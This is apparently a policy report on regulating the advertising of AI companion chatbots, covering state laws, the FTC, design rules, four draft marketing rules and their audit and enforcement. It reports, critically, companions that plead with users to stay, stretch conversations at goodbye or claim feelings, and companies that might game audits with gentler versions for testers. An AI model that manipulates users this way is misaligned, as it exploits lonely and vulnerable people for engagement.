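ITIF argues that much of the internet relies on targeted advertising instead of fees, so a ban would leave children with fewer free or cheap services, and poorer families would lose most. It also thinks critics misunderstand how targeted advertising works. Most online services sell advertisers the chance to show an advertisement to a group, such as 13- to 17-year-olds in Ohio, without selling them children's personal data or telling them who saw it. Instead of a ban, ITIF would require companies to disclose paid content, as the FTC already does for search results and influencers.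 It also prefers Utah's law to a ban.

The cost argument is strong against a ban on all in-chat advertising, because advertising brought in nearly half of Character.AI's revenue in August 2026. It is weaker against California's approach, which leaves companies some advertising income. The privacy argument doesn't cover advertisements timed to what a child has just confided, which are cruel and can hurt her even if the advertiser never learns her name.

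ITIF's arguments also concern advertisements that fund chatbots, not those that promote them. Keeping companion advertisements out of a children's game wouldn't reduce an educational chatbot's income, although the game would lose a little of its own.

### Advertisements for companions themselves

None of the duties in SB 243, SB 1119 or S9051-B limits where a company may advertise a companion or what the advertisement may promise. The closest provision is SB 243's requirement that companies tell users companions may not be suitable for some minors, but people see that notice when they use the product, not in advertisements.

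Other states may have gone further. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), compiled before California and New York passed their latest chatbot laws, lists 16 enacted laws in 15 states. Its "advertising restrictions" category covers only advertisements within chatbot conversations, so a state with a blank entry there may still restrict advertising for companions.

At least one state, Illinois, restricts advertising for a related service. Since August 2025, it has forbidden companies to advertise therapy, including therapy by AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. The rule would apply to a companion sold as a therapist but not to one sold as a girlfriend who is "always here for you". General consumer law covers some of what this rule does not. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed professional, and in October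 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had harmed children and deceived adults (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can already act against false advertising for companions, and it may soon know more than anyone else about how companies optimise and promote them. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI's developer, to describe how they make money from engagement, test for harm, and use advertising and disclosures to inform users and parents about risks. The study carries no penalties by itself. If the FTC published the companies' test results in aggregate, those results could settle much of premise 1 and perhaps some of premise 4.

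The FTC's 2026 subpoenas are part of a separate investigation. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending them to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. The agency reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A finding of deception could limit what the companies can claim about their chatbots, but the investigation doesn't seem to be mainly about companionship.

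The Federal Trade Commission would struggle to ban truthful advertising of AI companions to children on its own. After it proposed limits on television advertising to young children in the late 1970s, Congress barred it from using its authority over unfair advertising to adopt that rule or a substantially similar one. Companies would argue that a ban on advertising companions to children is similar enough to fall under that restriction. A general limit would therefore probably have to come from Congress or the states.

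### Recalls and defective products

Companies can now sell a companion to millions of people while researchers spend years working out what it does to them. Under Gaia Bernstein's public-health framework, which includes recalls and safety tests before launch, uncertainty about a companion's effects would delay its launch instead of exposing users to the risk. The framework would also bind every company at once, which addresses her worry that a company making its companion safer alone would lose out to competitors.

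Companions are harder to approve than drugs, mainly because they change much faster. Meta typically tested each version of its characters for a week, which is too short for a trial to show that a chatbot doesn't displace friendships. A regulator would have to approve limits on behaviour, such as no romantic talk with minors and no appeals for users to stay, and then check that new versions stayed within them. That is close to a design rule with an inspection before launch. The inspections could also favour Meta, which can afford them more easily than a start-up.

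If lawmakers fully applied Bernstein's comparison with medicines, they would also limit marketing. An American drug company may promote a medicine only for uses the regulator has approved. A similar rule for companions would forbid companies from making health claims, to adults as well as minors, until they had trials to support them.

Public Citizen regards companions as defective products and wants companies to fix them or stop supplying them to children. A company can test and change its model, while parents can't inspect it or know what it will say. The group's model state law therefore aims to keep human-like companions away from minors and doesn't rely on advertising limits. New York has taken much the same approach.

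On this view, an advertising limit could do harm if lawmakers passed it instead of a safety rule and considered the problem solved. That is a good argument for passing the safety rule first, but it doesn't show that the two conflict. Governments recall dangerous toys and also ban misleading advertisements for toys that stay on sale.

ITIF objects that bans would cut young people off from support when no friend or relative is available. Some use chatbots to talk privately about their health or sexuality because they feel unsafe raising these subjects at home. That benefit is plausible, though nobody has measured it in minors. New York's law preserves part of it by still letting teenagers ask an assistant for information. But the law doesn't allow the chatbot to remember a personal matter the next day, so the teenager would have to explain it again.

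### How the tools compare

The judgements in this table are rough, and much depends on how a government drafts each rule.

| Tool | What it targets | Speed | Enforceability | Privacy cost | Effect on adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on advertising to minors | Recruitment of minors | Months | Good through large platforms; poor against small foreign sellers | Low if platforms use age data they already hold | Small |
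| Ban on all paid advertising | Recruitment of everyone | Months, then probable court cases in the US | Fairly good | Very low | Some never hear of a product they would value |
| Access ban for minors | All companion use by minors | Months to a year | Moderate; some children get round it | High, because adults must prove their age | Age checks |
| Design duties | Particular features and replies | A year or more | Good for visible features; poor for training methods | High if only minors get the safer version | Small if the rule covers only minors |
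| Liability | Harm that someone can prove | Years | Good against rich companies | Private chats may come out in court | Companies may become more cautious |
| Tax | Spending or time | About a year | Good for app-store purchases | Low, unless it counts hours | Heavy or paying users pay more |
| Parental controls | Minors with attentive parents | Weeks | Depends on parents | Parents may see private chats | Almost none |

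Liability is the only one of these tools that compensates people who have already been harmed. It also doesn't require lawmakers to predict which feature will prove dangerous. But it is weakest against companies in financial trouble. Character.AI is in bankruptcy, where people with claims against it may have to share what is left with its other creditors. Lawsuits also favour severe, provable harm, so a company that causes a million people to lose some sleep faces little legal risk.

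A tax would be hard to apply to companions. O'Donoghue and Rabin's tax works by raising the price, but fewer than 5% of companion users subscribe, so a tax on purchases would miss nearly everyone else. The government could tax time instead. At 10 cents an hour, the company would owe $6 a month for a person who chatted two hours a day, about 14 times what Character.AI's average user brings in. The company would probably end free use or limit it to a few minutes a day. That might reduce heavy use, but the company would have to report how long people chat, and users who couldn't pay would lose the product.

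ITIF prefers parental controls and a "child flag", a setting that identifies the user as underage to every app on a device. A parent would set it once, and adults wouldn't have to prove their age. ITIF argues that families differ, so a parent can judge better than a legislature whether a 16-year-old should have a chatbot that remembers conversations. The flag intrudes less on privacy than an identity check and could also keep companion advertisements off a child's phone. But it is optional, so children whose parents are absent, busy or unaware of it would get no protection, and some of them may be the loneliest users. California deals with this by making its limits the default, so that a child without a linked parent's account can't remove them.

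ITIF also rejects comparisons with alcohol and tobacco because all brands of those products contain the same dangerous substances, while chatbots differ from one another. This supports design rules, which distinguish between good and bad companions, over a blanket advertising ban. But it doesn't rule out marketing limits, since gambling products also differ greatly in risk and many governments restrict advertising for all of them.

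### If a design rule worked

A design rule that made companions safe would remove most of the reason to restrict their advertising. Suppose companions do 100 units of harm to teenagers in a state, and an advertising ban would cut both use and harm by 10%. On its own, the ban would prevent 10 units of harm. If a design rule had already removed 80 units, the same ban would prevent only 2. It would also keep teenagers from hearing about companions that were now safer and more likely to do them good.

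California's law could achieve a lot of this for children from July 2027, but it may fall well short. Its limits on time and notifications are easy to check, but its limits on praise and emotional reliance are harder to check because they depend on what a chatbot says in millions of private conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment and engagement peak at the same level of warmth, so a companion might obey every listed rule and still be hard to give up. Sellers abroad may also ignore design rules. Platforms can make these sellers harder to find by refusing their advertisements, even if no regulator can make them change the product.

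Some design rules, such as those that turn off notifications or forbid appeals to buy gifts, already act as marketing limits because they restrict how a company promotes a companion to its existing users. In California, an extra rule on re-engagement messages would add very little for children but a lot for adults, because the state's laws barely restrict those messages when they are sent to adults.

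An advertising rule could also make design rules more effective. A government could let companies advertise only companions that have passed an independent test covering, among other things, how they respond when a user says goodbye. Companies would then have a reason to submit to testing even where the law didn't require it. This would help most where audits are weak, as they are for small companies in California.

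### If minors could not use companions

An access ban for minors would simplify the question of advertising to them, but governments would still have to decide whether minors may see advertisements for companions, as every government that forbids selling cigarettes to children must decide for cigarette advertisements. Some children will get round an age check, as BEUC's testers did at Character.AI, and an advertisement in a game may prompt them to try. A 17-year-old who obeys the ban can also come to prefer a brand that she may use a few months later.

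A state with a valid ban on minors' access could add a narrow advertising rule at little legal risk. The rule would help less than in a state without a ban, and its benefit would depend on how many minors evade the age checks. New York could measure this after January by surveying teenagers about which chatbots they use and how they found them.

In-chat advertising to minors would also remain an issue, because teenagers in New York may keep using general assistants and S9051-B has no specific rule on which products these assistants may advertise to them. California's limits on using a child's conversations for advertising would fill that gap.

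Banning minors from companions doesn't settle whether marketing to adults should be restricted. Once adults had proved their age, a companion could still send them any number of messages, flatter them and ask them to stay. The case for a new marketing rule for adults is therefore strongest for re-engagement messages and unsupported health claims, where few of these laws protect adults.

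## What a marketing rule for companions would say, tested on cases

California and New York don't limit advertising for companions, so their laws contain no marketing rule to test. The four options below are illustrations that use wording from British advertising rules where possible. The five products used to test them are hypothetical, and the verdicts are this report's judgements, not rulings by a court or regulator.

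### Four options

- **Option A, minors.** No one may advertise a companion to under-18s, or in a way likely to appeal strongly to them.
- **Option B, content.** No advertisement may promise that a companion cures loneliness, claim that it is conscious or has feelings, or present it as better than human company.
- **Option C, targeting and messages.** No one may aim companion advertisements at people who appear lonely, bereaved or in crisis. No company may send re-engagement messages to users who haven't asked for them.
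- **Option D, paid promotion.** No one may pay to promote a companion, whether through advertisements, influencers or sponsorship.

Each option includes the ones before it. Otherwise option D would leave re-engagement messages alone, because companies don't pay anyone to carry them.

Option A follows the gambling rules of the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which writes the UK's code for non-broadcast advertising. Those rules also say that nobody who seems under 25 may play a significant role in a gambling advertisement, with narrow exceptions. This restriction would be hard to apply to companions, because anime characters have no real age and many look like teenagers. Online, option A should rely on accounts that platforms have confirmed belong to adults, because audience thresholds still allow too many advertisements that minors see.

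Lawmakers shouldn't copy the British rules on loneliness word for word. CAP forbids advertisements from implying that drinking can overcome loneliness, and has a similar rule for gambling. But a few hours' relief from loneliness is the best-supported benefit of companions, so applying the same rule to them would ban a true claim. Option B bars only promises to cure loneliness. The table applies Option B to slogans that companies have used.

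| Slogan | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI: "AI that feels alive" | Fails | Suggests consciousness |
| AI Girlfriend Spicy Chat: "Never get ghosted again" | Fails | Presents software as better than people, who may leave |
| Friend: "I'll never bail on dinner plans" | Fails | Makes the same comparison |
| Candy AI: "She never ignores and always wants your attention" | Fails | Claims that software wants something |
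| Aurai: "just a friend who gets you" | Borderline | Could be sales talk or a claim of real understanding |
| Replika: "you'll always have someone to talk to" | Borderline | "Someone" suggests a person, and "always" is untrue if the service closes |
| Paradot: "provide support, companionship, solace" | Passes | Describes a benefit without promising a cure |

The ASA ruled against Candy AI's advertisement because of how it portrayed women. Option B would also prohibit an advertisement that made the same promise about a boyfriend.

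Option B doesn't stop a character from claiming to be conscious once the user has started chatting. ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* explains that the British code covers advertisements but not the products they promote. Yet claims made in the chat may matter more. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations went on for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to run longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or sentience. These are only correlations, and people already absorbed in a conversation may have drawn such messages out of the chatbot.

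The targeting part of option C has a less obvious gap, which is that ads can reach lonely people without anyone choosing to target them. An advertiser can ask a platform to find whoever is most likely to install the app, and the platform's software may learn from earlier installations that people who have just gone through a break-up are good prospects. To prevent this, the rule would have to limit how platforms select the audience, for example by letting them use a person's age and the content of the page but not the person's past behaviour.

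The rule on messages would change current practice a lot. Rauh and colleagues found that all five apps they tested encouraged regular visits, for instance by sending notifications or expressing worry when the user had been away. Linky and Paradot reward users with in-app currency for turning on notifications, so the rule should also ban companies from offering rewards for consent. It should exempt reminders the user has set and messages about billing and security.

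Option D needs a broad definition of payment. Paradot and HiWaifu give users in-app currency for inviting friends, and Linky rewards them for following it on TikTok or YouTube. Rauh and colleagues also saw an advertisement inside Paradot for a scheme that paid people to post convincing praise of the app, though they couldn't tell whether Paradot was involved. Under Option D, companies could still describe a companion on their own websites and in app stores.

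### Which products the rule would cover

A rule could apply to a product because of how the company markets it, what it can do, or whether the company optimises it for engagement. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, found versions of the first two in American bills. The federal GUARD Act covers chatbots designed or marketed to simulate a relationship, while California's SB 243 defines them by capability. Bills based on a New York measure define them by behaviour, covering chatbots that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions and keep up a dialogue on personal topics.

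The bills seem to treat engagement mainly as conduct to restrict. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists limits in California, Hawaii and New Mexico on manipulating engagement.

| Trigger | How a company could evade it | Where it reaches too far |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Sell the same characters as a storytelling game and let users call them girlfriends | A game that advertises one romance among many plots |
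| Capability | Drop one listed feature, or add a simple game to claim a video-game exemption | Nearly every general assistant |
| Engagement optimisation | Train on a stand-in, such as "satisfaction", that rises with time spent | Language tutors, exercise apps and chatbots that are simply getting better |

A Virginia state study, the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), argues against basing rules on how a chatbot is marketed. It concludes that separating companions from other chatbots people use for companionship isn't meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying technology and the design. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) also describes overlapping uses of companions and assistants. The argument is strong for safety rules, since a chatbot can mishandle a suicidal user whatever its maker calls it, but weaker for an advertising rule, which regulates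 the marketing itself.

An advertising rule would therefore work best if it applied to individual advertisements. It could cover any advertisement that presents a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. OpenAI could then freely advertise ChatGPT's help with spreadsheets, but would have to follow the rule when advertising ChatGPT as a friend. If a company stopped promising friendship to avoid the rule, the rule would have achieved part of its purpose. To catch companion apps advertised as storytelling apps, the rule should also cover advertisements that lead to an app whose store page or opening screen offers a partner.

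A rule on re-engagement messages needs a different trigger, because the messages might not advertise anything. Basing the trigger on what a product can do works fairly well. A broad definition would also cover ordinary assistants, but they would only have to ask users whether they want messages.

Engagement optimisation is a poor trigger for the rule because a regulator would have to prove it using records that only the company has. It makes more sense to exempt companies that prove they don't optimise for engagement.

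Agarwal and colleagues suggest sorting companions by risk instead, with stricter requirements for roles such as romantic partner. But in their own data, companions in coach and guardian roles were more often linked to damage in daily life, so it is too early to write those tiers into law.

### Five products

This table shows which triggers would cover each product.

| Product | Marketed as a relationship | Able to sustain one | Optimised for engagement |
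|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic app that charges by the message | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Flat-fee companion with no retention target | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| General assistant with a warm persona and memory | Only in some advertisements | Yes | Depends on the company |
| Clinically tested mental-health chatbot | Usually as treatment | Probably | Possibly, to keep patients in treatment |
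| Language tutor with streaks | No | Usually not | Yes |

A marketing rule could cover **the romantic app** more easily than the other products, but the app would be the hardest to fix. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a goodbye reply that hinted at something left to say drew about 3.4 more messages than a neutral one. At 10 cents a message, the hint would earn an extra 34 cents, or about $10 a month from a user who says goodbye once a day, although the trick would probably wear off.

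Options A and B would clean up this app's advertisements, and option C would stop its characters from starting paid conversations uninvited. None of the four options would stop a character from prolonging a conversation the user started. Preventing that would take a design rule, or at least clear prices. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would require clearer pricing for purchases made with in-app currencies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026).

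**The flat-fee companion** would have little trouble complying with options A to C. The company could truthfully say that the companion never asks users to stay, and people who wanted messages could ask for them. Option D would be badly counterproductive, because it would stop the company from advertising a calmer product.

But a flat fee and a plain design don't guarantee good behaviour. Nomi has no games, levels or shop, yet when Rauh and colleagues tested it, its character pleaded with the tester to stay. A company without a retention target may also have copied its replies from a company that has one.

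**The general assistant** shows how much the choice of trigger matters. Option D with a capability trigger would ban all of the assistant's paid advertising, which is plainly too much. A trigger based on the individual advertisement would leave nearly all of its marketing legal, including much of the marketing that recruits people who later confide in it. An advertising rule can't do much about someone who downloads a chatbot for work and then starts talking to it about a divorce. Option C would still help by letting that person choose whether the assistant may ask the next morning how they are feeling.

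The options could do the most damage when applied to **the mental-health chatbot**. If a good trial found that it reduced depression, Option C would still stop the company from targeting advertisements at people who seem depressed, the very people it could help. If the trial had also measured loneliness, Option B might block a true statement about it.

Two changes would fix most of this. The rule could permit any health claim that matches the results of a trial of the product, and it could let the company advertise to people who search for help with depression, since they chose to look. The ASA's advice would still apply. The ASA recommends against implying that an AI service can replace a qualified therapist, and it strongly discourages claims that such apps are suitable in emergencies.

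A company could easily use "clinically tested" as a loophole by running a trial on 40 people, or by testing a cautious version and then selling a friendlier one. The permission should therefore cover only the tested version and close variants.

**The language tutor** should fall outside the rule, but a rule triggered by engagement would cover it. Streaks, which count consecutive days of practice, are designed to bring people back. Many learners want that push, and it would be absurd to ban advertisements for French lessons because of it. Ordinary advertising law can deal with abuses. The ASA ruled against the dance app Dancebit for advertising itself as free when users had to pay first and complete a 28-day streak to get a refund (Gordons LLP's *ASA ruling on Dance App* (2026)).

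The answer would change if the tutor gained a character who remembered the learner's private life and sent him messages saying she missed him. Option C should cover those messages, but the tutor's advertisements for French lessons should stay outside the rule.

### An exemption for products that don't optimise for engagement

Under option D, a government could exempt any companion whose maker shows that it doesn't optimise the product for engagement. CAP similarly treats drinks of up to 0.5% alcohol more leniently than beer, though it also restricts advertising for these drinks. A laboratory can measure alcohol content in minutes, but no single number shows whether a company optimises a chatbot for engagement. An audit would need at least three kinds of evidence.

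Company records are the most direct evidence, because they show whether the company chooses new versions because they raise engagement. Conversations alone can't show this. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses about 47,000 messages to infer how three chatbots respond to vulnerable users, but it states that its method can't recover a company's training objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes that AI companies are reluctant to give auditors access to their models. An exemption from the marketing rule would give them a reason to agree, because they would lose their advertising if they refused.

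**Tests of behaviour** would show whether the product matches the records. Auditors could start with *INTIMA* (2025), a set of 368 prompts for checking whether a chatbot encourages or resists attempts to treat it as a companion. They could also test every new version with simulated users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), an AI model played each of 30 types of vulnerable user three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations.

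The sample has to be large. Flourish gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

Some tests also have to last for weeks, because a single session can't show how a model's behaviour changes over time. Chu and colleagues found that, over four weeks, GPT-4.1 came to ask distressed users fewer follow-up questions and more often set boundaries or referred them elsewhere, which may or may not be an improvement.

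**Users' own reports** are the third kind. If a change raised retention, a later survey of a random sample of users could help show whether they were glad they had spent the extra time.

### Would companies redesign their products?

The exemption would change a company's behaviour only if advertising were worth more to it than the engagement it gave up. Chai's best reward model raised 30-day retention by about 30%. If income rose in proportion, a company giving up a gain of that size would lose about 23% of its income (1 − 1/1.3). Advertising would have to bring in about 30% more users, after covering its own cost, to make up the loss.

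Some makers of small apps might well accept that bargain, because they have few other ways to become known. Meta probably wouldn't, since it can recruit users on Instagram without paying anyone. The bargain also exists only where the government has banned the advertising. An exemption from option A or B would be perverse, because it would reward good design by letting a company advertise to children or make false claims. In the United States, courts would probably strike down option D for adults, so companies would gain little from the exemption.

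Companies could game it in several ways:

- They could train the chatbot to do well on published test prompts.
- They could give new accounts, which testers tend to use, a gentler version.
- They could pass the audit and then change the product.
- They could get one mild companion exempted and use its advertisements to promote a brand that also sells a manipulative one.

CAP already deals with the last of these tricks in its approach to alcohol advertising. If an advertisement uses a brand name shared with an ordinary beer and doesn't mention the alcohol-free version, CAP treats the name as a reference to alcohol. A companion rule could likewise require every exempt advertisement to name the exempt product. Detecting the other tricks requires secret prompts, aged test accounts and unannounced repeat tests.

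The choice of auditor also matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about the largest AI developers, recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and industry. For companions, it would be simpler for the regulator to assign the auditor and set the fee. The fee would still be hardest on small companies, which are the most likely to seek the exemption, so a government might have to subsidise it.

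### Enforcing the rule against foreign sellers

Gambling operators licensed in Britain must follow the advertising codes as a condition of their licence, so a company that ignores the ASA risks losing its right to operate. Selling an AI companion requires no licence, so the makers of Aurai and SoulTalk did not face that risk when they ignored the ASA.

Platforms and app stores are the obvious substitute, but evidence from a much clearer prohibition, the ban on child sexual abuse imagery, is discouraging. Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* identified 332 advertisements with such imagery that had run on Facebook and Instagram in 2026. Of these, 298 led to AI image or video apps in Apple's or Google's store, 253 of them to apps from developers based in China. Many of the advertisements came from Facebook pages for people or businesses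 that appeared not to exist, and Meta's authorised resellers in China had placed several.

By 1 September Meta had removed 183 of the 332. It received the investigators' findings the next day and removed the other 149 within hours. Meta can evidently act fast when given a list, but its own review had let through material that is illegal almost everywhere, so it would be unlikely to try harder to catch an unlawful slogan about loneliness.

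Once they knew about the apps, the app stores also acted. Apple took down the three on one of the investigators' lists that were still available, and Google suspended all those reported to it. Apple said the developers had first submitted apps that followed its rules and revealed the forbidden features later. Companion companies could do the same by submitting a storytelling game and adding girlfriend characters after approval.

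A registration scheme would help with this. App stores could list companions only from companies that had registered, named a legal representative in the country and paid a deposit against fines. If a company didn't answer the regulator, the stores would delist its app. This would be much cheaper than a full licence, but it would miss companies that sell through websites. To reach those, a regulator would have to act against advertising platforms and payment companies.

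Outside checks also depend on records. Meta's public library keeps advertisements for a year if they ran in the EU or the UK, but removes most American ones as soon as they stop running. A rule should require platforms to keep every companion advertisement in a public archive, with the advertiser's name and the number of people the advertisement reached.

### Influencers and national borders

Influencers are easier to regulate than foreign developers when they live in the country that makes the rule, but it can be hard to tell whether they are advertising. A betting company, Oddschecker, told the ASA that Instagram posts featuring the footballers Harry Kane and Erling Haaland were editorial, but the ASA upheld a complaint about them (Gordons LLP's *ASA ruling on online betting platform* (2026)). CAP's gambling rules also cover affiliates, who promote a company on its behalf. A companion rule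 should cover them too, and should count in-app currency and free subscriptions as payment. It should exempt fans who share funny conversations without being paid, even though their posts may recruit as many users as an advertisement.

American states would each have to enforce their own version of the rule. ITIF counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that differing state laws would complicate compliance. This is a smaller problem for advertising than for product design, because advertisers can already choose which states see an ad.

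The EU may soon have stronger tools. On 11 November 2026, the Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act, along with a new regulation on cross-border enforcement. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Act would turn the current directive on unfair practices into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would add nearly twenty specific duties. Fines for cross-border abuses could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

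The proposal covers addictive design and influencer marketing, so it would address some of what the four options miss. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports the Commission's estimate that it could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, but she argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of its ideas but question its scope and whether it would protect people effectively. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal. Even if they pass it unchanged, a fine of 6% of turnover won't deter a developer with no staff or money in Europe unless app stores and platforms can also block it.
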